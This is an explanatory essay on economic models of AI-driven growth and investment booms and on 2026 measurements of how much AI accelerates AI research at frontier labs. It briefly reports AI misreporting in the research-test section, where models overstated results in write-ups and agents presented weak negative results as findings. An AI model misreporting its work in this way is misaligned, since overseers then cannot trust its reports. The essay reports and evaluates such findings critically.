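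A 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes suggests how it could happen by accident. In the model, a machine can make either goods for people or copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. Hadfield and Koh (2025), who describe the model in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of economic research, explain that prices stop directing resources well if buyers cannot reliably tell mutants from ordinary machines. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is a mutant, the number of mutants grows by 10% a year, and the other machines only replace themselves. Mutants would be in the majority after about 73 years, although nobody had wanted more of them. The obvious remedy is inspection, since the accident depends on inspection being unreliable.

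Korinek regards large technology companies as early cases of artificial agents, because they absorb growing amounts of resources while shareholders have little control. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his estimate that this part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade, while the human part had almost stagnated. But Google and Facebook earned their money in those years from businesses that wanted to reach human customers, so their growth is evidence of feedback but little evidence that the loop could sustain itself without those customers.

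### Three technical loops

The models so far treat all machines alike. For AI, three separate loops could make the next round of building easier.

Better algorithms let the same chips do more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026) that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, a job that took 900 chips would take 300 a year later and 100 the year after. If AI does the research, the freed chips can run more AI researchers to look for still better algorithms.

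AI can also help design better chips, which provide more computing power for the same money. And AI can increase the output of the whole economy, part of which pays for more chips.

These loops run at different speeds. A better algorithm can start working on existing chips almost at once, which is why Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers dramatic progress possible within months even if computing power stays fixed. A better chip has to be manufactured first, and making more chips takes money as well as factories. Only the loop that makes more chips depends on AI earning an income. A laboratory could run the algorithm loop at a loss for a while, as long as someone paid for its electricity.

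### When growth becomes explosive

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". But better machines do not guarantee one, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask when the loops are strong enough to overcome this. In its simplest form, the question comes down to one equation:

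$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^{1-b}$$

Here $y$ is the level of technology or output, and $b$ measures how far diminishing returns outweigh the loops. Dividing by $y$ gives a percentage growth rate of $y^{-b}$. Starting from $y = 1$, three values of $b$ lead to very different results:

| Time | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0$ | $b = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
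| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When $b$ is 0.5, diminishing returns outweigh the loops. Output keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 100% at the start to 50% when output reaches 4 and 10% when it reaches 100. When $b$ is 0, the two balance and growth stays at 100%. When $b$ is −0.5, the loops outweigh diminishing returns, and the solution is $y = 1/(1 - t/2)^2$, which has no finite value at time 2. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

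No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. A negative $b$ also doesn't mean anything dramatic will happen soon. With a starting value of 1 and time measured in years, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the size of $b$, which is two years when $b$ is −0.5 and 100 years when $b$ is −0.01. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

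In these growth models, AI investment becomes self-sustaining when each pound spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a pound of output. Suppose the owners spend £1 on AI and it brings back 50p, which they spend on more AI, which brings back 25p, and so on. Their total spending comes to £2. If each pound brought back 90p, the total would be £10, and if each brought back £1, the total would never stop growing. A little more automation can therefore matter a great deal near the threshold.

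In Davidson and colleagues' model, the threshold for explosive growth depends on three things: workers' share of national income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using estimates from past research, they calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of tasks in every sector, and that the long-run growth rate doubles if it does 8%. Automating chip research does several times more to bring about explosive growth than automating the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished relatively slowly.

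Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. In it, output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and they describe their results as a statement about what is possible.

### Bottlenecks

The low figure of 13% depends on the model's assumption that doing far more of one task can make up for not doing more of another. Under this assumption, more AI work always increases output. If AI did 13% of all work and no other inputs mattered, 1,000 times as much AI work would multiply output by about 2.5, and a million times as much would multiply it by six.

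Suppose a builder needs 100 days to finish a house, and each task can't start until the one before is done. If AI does 13 days' worth of tasks instantly, the other 87 days remain, and the builder can finish about 15% more houses a year. Making the AI a thousand times better at those same tasks adds nothing, because they already take no time. Most of the benefit comes from automating the last tasks. If AI took over 50 days of the work, the builder could finish twice as many houses, and if it took over 99 days, 100 times as many.

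Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They studied key sectors of the American economy and found that automation accounts for about half of past productivity growth, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They also found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a machine that only matches a worker today would be about twice as productive as the worker in 24 years. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. But the remaining human tasks hold back overall growth, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

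Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but reply that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. In the house example, if the human part of the work halved every year, from 87 days to 44 to 22, the number of houses built would double every year, even if no task could start until the one before it was finished. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

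The past pace of automation is good evidence about that only if AI automates work in roughly the way earlier machines did. A system that can learn many kinds of work at once might automate work much faster. But in his 2025 lecture, Korinek puts the purely cognitive part of the economy at only 10% to 20%, so even superhuman thinking could not automate most work without robots. He expects this to attract a lot of investment in robots, and he expects people to partly get around other bottlenecks, for example by designing equipment that uses less energy.

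### Land and energy

Ricardo's objection applies to machines as much as to farmers. A fixed resource that nothing can replace eventually stops growth, even when machines do all the work.

Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is a long way off. Natural resources account for less than 5% of national income, and that share is not rising appreciably. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. Rare earth metals exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can mine and refine more.

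The comparison with sunlight offers only limited reassurance. At 25% annual growth, an economy whose energy use grew in line with its output would use 5,000 times as much energy after about 38 years. It could therefore expand a great deal, but not forever, at least on Earth. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources that are cheap today could also take a much larger share of income once they became scarce.

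In a model with a milder limit, land always receives 5% of income and better technology can partly make up for the shortage. Growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share, so progress of 1% a year gives 20% growth. In today's economy, where workers are the fixed input and receive about two-thirds of income, the same progress gives 1.5%. Land would prevent explosive growth if progress stayed at 1%, but growth would still be more than ten times as fast as it is now. If technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop too.

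### Ideas that get harder to find

Research faces a different limit, which is how much each round of discoveries expands the capacity for the next. Suppose AI doubles research on algorithms, and the resulting discoveries let the same chips run three times as many AI researchers. The next round starts with more than enough researchers to repeat the gain, so progress accelerates. If the discoveries let the chips run only 1.5 times as many, each round is weaker than the last.

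Forethought compared how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the research effort behind it has grown. It concluded that software has probably improved faster, which would mean that growth in AI would accelerate.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects that this comparison overlooks that more researchers help only if they can do useful work at the same time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and try again. AI research has the same problem, since some experiments must wait for the results of others, and a million researchers may duplicate one another's work.

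So the outcome depends on how quickly people or AI get better at dividing research into parts. If this ability keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusion holds. If it improves more slowly than their number but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. AI researchers have some advantages in dividing work, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce explosive growth, but says almost nobody has studied how well the work divides. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

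### From possibility to forecast

Forecasts based on such models differ enormously because their makers choose different assumptions. In his lecture, Korinek cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), reports that in Jones and Tonetti's paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the same paper's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come sooner and growth therefore to reach at least 30%. Korinek says he has no idea whether to expect 20% or 50%, and suggests asking instead how long robots and server farms together would take to double. A doubling time of two years would mean growth of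 about 41% a year.

The AI industry is also far from the simple machine economy because a data centre cannot build another data centre. A doubling time for the loop would have to account for the chip factories, power stations and builders too. Most of these models describe a whole economy in this way, so explosive growth in one of them would not mean that AI companies could do without everyone else. The money for more chips comes from the income of the whole economy, including what people spend.

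People also still decide what share of their income from the machines to reinvest. Trammell and Korinek show that, if machines keep improving, owners reinvesting less as they grew richer would not prevent explosive growth unless people became less and less willing to postpone consumption as their wealth increased. Unlike savers in that model, who know what their investments will earn, investors in AI have to guess, and their guesses about future profits affect both share prices and how much they build.

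## A model of an investment boom that sustains itself

The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that investors' mistakes about AI could leave the economy permanently larger. In his model in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), investors overestimate what capital will earn and push its price too high, so companies build more of it. The new capital changes who receives the economy's income and how much they save. Prices later fall, but if companies have built enough by then, owners still find it worthwhile to replace what wears out.

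Other economists also think bubbles can do some good. In *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive*, Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026) distinguish destructive bubbles from constructive ones, some of which may aid long-term growth. Caballero claims more specifically that, with the same people and technology, an economy could settle at either of two levels of capital, and that a bubble could move it permanently from the lower to the higher.

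### How the loop works

The model has workers, who spend all their wages, and owners, who hold all the capital. Some capital is ordinary equipment. The rest is AI capital, such as a data centre, which does tasks that workers would otherwise do.

As AI capital does more of the work, a larger share of income goes to its owners. Richer owners want to save more, so they accept a lower return on their savings. This lowers the cost of funding, which makes it worthwhile to hold more capital. The feedback is financial, because each round of building makes the next easier to fund.

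Diminishing returns would normally stop the process early, but as in the growth models, AI removes that limit by adding labour along with capital. In Caballero's model, returns start to diminish again once AI use reaches a fixed ceiling, set by the supply of data and power or by organisations' capacity to absorb AI.

### Two curves that cross three times

One curve shows the return on capital, meaning the income that each unit earns its owners in a year. The other shows the cost of holding it, meaning what a unit must earn for owners to be content to keep it:

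$$\text{cost}(K) = \bar q\left(\delta + \frac{\rho}{1+\theta\,\bar q K}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the amount of capital and $\delta$ is the share that wears out each year. Impatience, $\rho$, is the return that owners would demand if they saved only to spend later, and $\theta$ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. The replacement price, $\bar q$, is the price of capital at which companies build just enough to replace what wears out. The fraction shrinks as $K$ grows, because richer owners accept a lower return.

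An example with invented numbers, not Caballero's, shows how the curves can cross. Let $\delta$ and $\rho$ both be 0.05, and let $\theta$ and $\bar q$ both be 1. Companies start using AI when capital reaches 1 and hit the ceiling when it reaches 4. Between those points, the return stays at 0.07, while the cost, 0.05 + 0.05/(1 + $K$), falls from 0.075 to 0.06. The two are equal when capital is 1.5.

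The other crossings depend on the return outside the flat stretch. If capital earns a third of all income before AI arrives, as in Caballero's own illustration, they are at about 0.87 and 6.4:

| Capital | Return | Cost | What happens to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.083 | Grows |
| 0.87 | 0.077 | 0.077 | Stays (low state) |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.075 | Shrinks |
| 1.5 | 0.070 | 0.070 | Tipping point |
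| 4 | 0.070 | 0.060 | Grows |
| 6.4 | 0.057 | 0.057 | Stays (high state) |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.055 | Shrinks |

All three crossings are steady states, but the middle one, at 1.5, is unstable. An economy slightly below 1.5 falls to 0.87, and one slightly above it grows to 6.4.

A bubble makes a lasting difference only if AI is moderately productive. If the flat return were 0.08, it would exceed the cost from the moment companies started using AI, and the economy would reach the high state without a bubble. If the return were 0.055, it would always stay below the cost, and no bubble could have a lasting effect. Caballero's May version draws the same conclusion about AI that turns out much better or worse than expected.

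### Why accurate prices leave the economy in the low state

Suppose capital is at 1 and everybody knows the high state exists. A unit of capital earns 0.07 a year and loses 0.05 to wear, so it returns 2%, but at this level of wealth the owners want 2.5%. Paying 1.10 instead of 1 for the unit would reduce the return to about 1.4%. Investors might still pay that if they expected the price to keep rising, but it must eventually fall back to 1, its level in every steady state. Investors who foresee this will not pay enough to start the buildup of capital.

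When capital is 2, the owners are richer and require a return of only 1.7%. A 2% return exceeds that, so companies keep building even if everyone's beliefs are accurate. The high state can therefore sustain itself once the economy is past the tipping point, but investors with accurate beliefs will not push it past that point.

Caballero has changed his mind about whether a boom requires investors to be mistaken. In his May version, shared optimism could move the economy to the high state with investors' beliefs correct throughout, although a loss of confidence could send it back. He approximated how much owners save during the boom. In the June version, he derives their saving exactly, and there is no such path. This conclusion also depends on assumptions about how prices can move, which he checks in his numerical example but does not prove in general. It is therefore less certain that a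 boom requires a mistake than that two stable states can exist, which is a result in both versions.

### A race between optimism and building

If investors wrongly believe that capital will earn more than it does, they bid up its price and companies build more of it. The invented economy moves from the low state to the high one only if investors overestimate the return by more than one percentage point a year.

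At capital of 1, the owners want a return only half a percentage point higher than they get, but the optimism required is twice that gap. This is because they spend less when they earn 2% than they would if they earned 2.5%, and the less they spend, the higher the return they demand for saving.

The optimism required falls as capital accumulates. When capital, $K$, is between 1 and 1.5, the requirement is 0.02 × (1.5 − $K$), which is half a percentage point at 1.25 and zero at 1.5. By then, the owners' wealth supports the investment that initially depended on their optimism.

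Meanwhile the optimism fades, because investors see that the extra return is not arriving. If they start with an error of $x_0$, then after $t$ years it has fallen to

$$x_t = \frac{x_0}{1+h t}$$

where $h$ is how quickly they learn at the start. Suppose they begin by expecting an extra 3% a year. If $h$ is 0.5, the error has fallen to 1% after four years, and if $h$ is 0.1, that takes twenty. If capital is still no higher than 1 at that point, the boom fails.

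In Caballero's illustration, investors initially expect an extra 5% a year. The economy reaches the high state if that belief takes 20 years to fade by half, but not if it takes one year. If the belief never faded, just over 0.3% would be enough. Caballero also proves that no initial level of optimism will work if investors learn fast enough. Even a very strong belief does not help, because companies can build only so fast and their owners have to live on whatever is left after building.

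Prices fall whether the boom succeeds or fails. If capital has passed the tipping point, they decline gradually as the optimism fades, and building continues. If it has not, they drop suddenly, companies no longer replace everything that wears out, and capital shrinks back to where it started. But a sudden fall doesn't always mean the boom has failed. Prices decline gradually after a successful boom because the model's investors learn gradually. If capital were already at 2 and bad news destroyed their optimism in a day, prices would drop at once, but the return would still be high enough for building to continue.

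### Who gains and who pays

Workers in the model never earn less than they did before the boom. In the invented economy, output in the high state is about 2.7 times as large as in the low state. AI does as much work in the high state as all the human workers, so the workers' share of income falls from two-thirds to one-third. Their wages are about 37% higher than in the low state because total income is so much larger.

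Wages stay flat while AI use is spreading, because every unit of AI labour comes with its own ordinary equipment and workers have as much equipment as before. Wages rise again only after AI reaches its ceiling and owners keep adding equipment. In Korinek's example, by contrast, people and machines shared a fixed amount of land, and competition from machines pushed wages down.

The owners pay for the boom by spending less to fund the building and by buying at prices that assume a return they never receive. They end up richer if the boom succeeds, but Caballero shows that with enough initial optimism the sacrifice outweighs this gain.

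In Caballero's model, a failed boom leaves workers no worse off because he assumes that they always have jobs and own no shares or pensions that could lose value. A real bust could leave many people out of work, so his result is weak evidence of how workers would fare in one.

### Owners who value wealth for its own sake

Two stable states are possible only if $\theta$ is above zero, meaning that owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. If $\theta$ were zero, they would demand the same return however rich they were. In the invented economy, the cost would then be 0.10 at every level of capital, and the curves would cross once, at about 0.59. A bubble could still raise capital for a while, but capital would always fall back.

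With the other numbers unchanged, there are three crossings when $\theta$ is between 0.375 and 1.5. The high state does not exist below that range. Above it, the low state disappears because the owners want wealth so much that they build up to the high state even without a bubble to fool them.

This looks like a final goal, and an unusually open-ended one. In Caballero's equations, each doubling of the owners' spending adds the same amount to their satisfaction, so each extra pound spent adds less than the last. But each extra pound of wealth adds the same amount however much they already have, just as each extra paperclip has the same value to a paperclip maximiser.

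Yet capital in the high state settles at a fixed level and does not keep growing. If a flood reduced it from 6.4 to 5, the owners would rebuild to 6.4, and if somebody gave them enough machines to bring it to 8, they would let the extra ones wear out. A bigger flood that left capital at 1.2 would send the economy down to the low state.

The plateau depends on both the ceiling on AI use and what the owners want. Without the ceiling, the return in the invented economy would stay at 0.07 for ever. Owners who started with more than 1.5 units of capital would then spend 0.03 a year, however rich they became, and reinvest the rest. With 3 units they would reinvest half of their income after wear, and with 30 units 95% of it. Capital would grow without end at close to 2% a year, while wages stayed the same. This outcome is much closer to the paperclip story, although steady 2% growth is not explosive.

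Like Marx's merchant, even these owners would want wealth rather than the thing that brings it. A rise in the price of their existing machines would also satisfy them, since it would make them richer without adding any machines.

The model also doesn't show that real owners value expansion for its own sake. Caballero gives them a taste for wealth because it reproduces a pattern in research by Ludwig Straub, in which richer households spend a smaller part of any extra money. People could save that way because they want security, influence or an inheritance for their children. Wealth would then be an instrumental goal, but the cost of funds could still fall as owners grew richer, so evidence that the rich save more supports the loop even if they save for these reasons.

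### How much weight the model can bear

Caballero says his figures are illustrative and not calibrated to real data. In his example, capital is 1.15 in the low state, 1.28 at the tipping point and 1.53 in the high state, so a successful boom adds only a third to the economy's capital. The example works only if the flat return, which he sets at 0.0890, is between 0.0868 and 0.0904. A return about 3% lower would remove the high state. A higher ceiling on AI use would widen this range, and he proves that a high enough ceiling always produces a high state if AI earns more than it loses to wear.

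The model is also limited because it treats the economy as a single industry. When the high state sustains itself, the owners of all kinds of capital provide the funds, and people buy everything that the owners do not reinvest. The model does not show that AI companies could pay for their own expansion, and it includes nothing like a machine economy without human demand. It is therefore evidence that financial feedback is possible, but not that closure is possible.

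The most serious practical doubt is how long AI capital lasts. The economist Storm argues that specialised chips and servers risk becoming economically obsolete within two or three years. In the invented economy, if nothing else changes, the high state disappears once capital wears out at 6% a year instead of 5%. Equipment that lasted three years would lose about a third of its value annually, so it would be worth owning only if it earned far more than 0.07. In the May version, Caballero accepts that faster obsolescence can eliminate the high state, and adds that government deficits or higher borrowing costs could do the same.

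This also means that the capital remains after a bubble only if its owners choose to keep replacing what wears out. With 6.4 units wearing out at 5% a year, they have to replace 0.32 units a year, more than a third of all the capital the economy had in the low state. If they stopped, the data centres built during the boom would last only a few more years, however many there were.

### Other explanations of the boom

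*The AI investment race* (2026), by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, models a market where the winner takes most of the rewards. This leads competing firms to commit more capital than the technology justifies. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, he estimates that they invest around 50% more than would be best for society. They also borrow and take stakes in one another, so a bust can force them to sell specialised equipment cheaply, and larger booms end in worse busts.

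The owners in Caballero's model all share one belief and have no rivals or debts, so none of this can happen to them. In the model, a boom that installs more capital is more likely to last. But the spending that carries an economy past the tipping point could also leave firms with debts they cannot repay. New owners might then buy the data centres cheaply and maintain them, or a wave of bankruptcies might stop anyone from investing. Caballero's model cannot predict which would happen, but Rungcharoenkitkul's warning about debt is hard to dismiss because it draws on real accounts.

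Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, explain the surge in AI spending without assuming that investors are mistaken. They argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They infer from this spending that the firms must expect a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This is a sensible way to learn what investors believe, but it shows what AI will do only if those beliefs are right, and in Caballero's model the same surge would come from investors' mistakes.

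The models also differ on interest rates. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the prospect of an AI boom raises the rate on safe loans by about half a percentage point. Caballero expects rates to rise during the boom but end up lower than before, and in the invented economy they fall from about 2.7% in the low state to 0.7% in the high one. He cites a 2025 finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI releases. That fits his prediction, but yields also fall when investors expect slower growth or want safer investments, so it is weak evidence for his loop in particular.

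## Measurements of how far AI builds AI

Caballero's loop works through investors' savings. In the technical loop, AI speeds up the building of better AI. This loop became easier to observe in 2026, when AI companies began to publish figures about their own research. At Anthropic, AI now writes nearly all the code, and the best outside estimate is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It is much less clear whether one speed-up leads to another.

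### Counting code and hours

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Claude could write 90% of the code while doing much less than 90% of the engineering. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run keeps failing, asks Claude for a 300-line fix and rewrites ten of the lines. Claude has written 97% of the code, but the engineer found the fault. The 45-fold figure is even harder to interpret. In June, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the reported increase in code per day was only eightfold, according to The Decoder. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but if the amount of code measured progress, Anthropic's research would have become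 more than five times faster over one summer.

In *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), MIT Sloan reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes and ten releases a month. With those increases, it would make 280 changes and 13 releases, so each release would contain about 22 changes instead of ten. If the extra changes made each release better, you would expect more downloads. Releases probably rose less because someone still has to decide what is worth building, review it and test it, and those steps have not sped up as much. AI research has similar steps, and researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

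In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how long its agents ran and reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. But this measure counts eight hours spent on a dead end the same as eight hours spent solving a problem. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

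Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI observed that attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This may be better evidence of how far AI builds AI, because researchers would have little reason to stay away unless the agents were fixing their problems.

### How much of the work AI leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's overall research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Such an estimate requires breaking research into tasks and judging how much of each one AI does. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks for this purpose, with a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each one.

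Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, which may be too generous to work by a similar model. If the ratings were twice as high as they should be, the true share would be less than 0.5% in February and 13% in August, but it would still have grown by the same factor. The growth would be overstated if the ratings became more generous over those six months, perhaps because Anthropic changed the rating model or because Claude got better at describing its work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, although a high figure could alarm regulators as well as attract investors.

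OpenAI's data give some idea of what people still have to do. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Even if accurate, the 26% figure would not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did its share instantly and each task had to wait for the one before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 35% faster. The gain would be larger if AI also helped people with the tasks they lead, and smaller if AI mostly took over work that was not delaying other tasks.

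### How much faster one company is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, approached the question by measuring how quickly the models improve. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of general capability.

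According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate covers only one company, and mainly tasks with clear answers. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

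*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, such as from a company buying more chips, does not account for the acceleration in model improvement, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Anthropic's judgement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

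Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so and took no payment, so there is little reason to doubt its good faith. But its staff were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it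 plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval cannot show whether progress has doubled. According to FutureSearch, Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's own thresholds for automated AI research.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is quicker than an eleven-week investigation, but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised one such survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Even an accurate answer would have to be converted into an estimate of how much faster research goes overall, because an engineer who works four times as fast still has to wait for the same experiments.

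Estimates of how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress vary widely. Anthropic estimated that its staff's gain would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a 40-fold gain and argues that a fivefold gain would probably be enough. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the figure is about eightfold. If every doubling of staff productivity multiplies progress by the same factor, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's. METR would not be surprised by any of these.

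### Tests against human researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a controlled test of how well AI chooses experiments and interprets the results, so it does not depend on a company's records. It has eight open-ended tasks in areas such as selecting training data and training language models. Every participant, human or AI, got 40 hours of computing time on one chip. A separate AI wrote all the code, so programming skill made no difference. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

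Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had saved 20 hours of training, Sol's would have saved three hours and Fable's 24 minutes. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, even though the method was not new to them.

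Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of AI use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

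The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with a different model and software.

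These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the models differ. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 on TasteVal, so it was a little less efficient than the best experts there too.

The more important reason is that the jobs differ. In TasteVal, the AI has to raise a score it can see, whereas Epoch AI wanted an invention and Kirgis and colleagues wanted judgement about what would settle a question. The TasteVal results also show signs of weakness at both invention and judgement. An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

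The human experts in TasteVal did not invent anything either. They tuned or combined existing methods in 92% of their submissions and modified an existing method in the rest. So the AI's lack of inventions is no reason to dismiss its lead. Much ordinary research consists of adjusting known methods until they work better, and AI now seems to do that more cheaply than very good researchers. The tests don't provide similar evidence that AI can replace the people who choose the problems.

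### Whether one speed-up leads to the next

A measured doubling in the speed of AI development may or may not be the start of a feedback loop. Suppose AI has cut the time a company needs to build a generation of models from twelve months to six. The next generation might take three months, as in explosive growth, or six months again. Cotra's most striking claim, that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, applies only if the acceleration compounds.

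Some evidence suggests that AI progress might keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. In TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But efficiency measures how soon a model reaches a given score. The quality of a model's final result after the full 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant acceleration. AI is therefore reaching good results much sooner, but its best results are improving at about the same pace as before. The speedup helps a laboratory that is short of compute, but it is weaker evidence of a loop than it appears from the three-month figure.

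Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to an economic model of AI research. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress in algorithms would sustain itself under most of the model's estimates of how much it helps to have better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the upper half of those estimates, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of the spending. By Anthropic's own count, people still led about three-quarters of its research and development in August.

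The AI Futures Project is more confident. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The forecast extrapolates from a speed-up like the one METR measured, so it should not count as another observation that the speed-up is growing.

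### Where the computing power goes

A company can use its chips to develop new models or to run existing ones for customers, and the split gives a rough measure of how much AI goes into making AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the $5 billion went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

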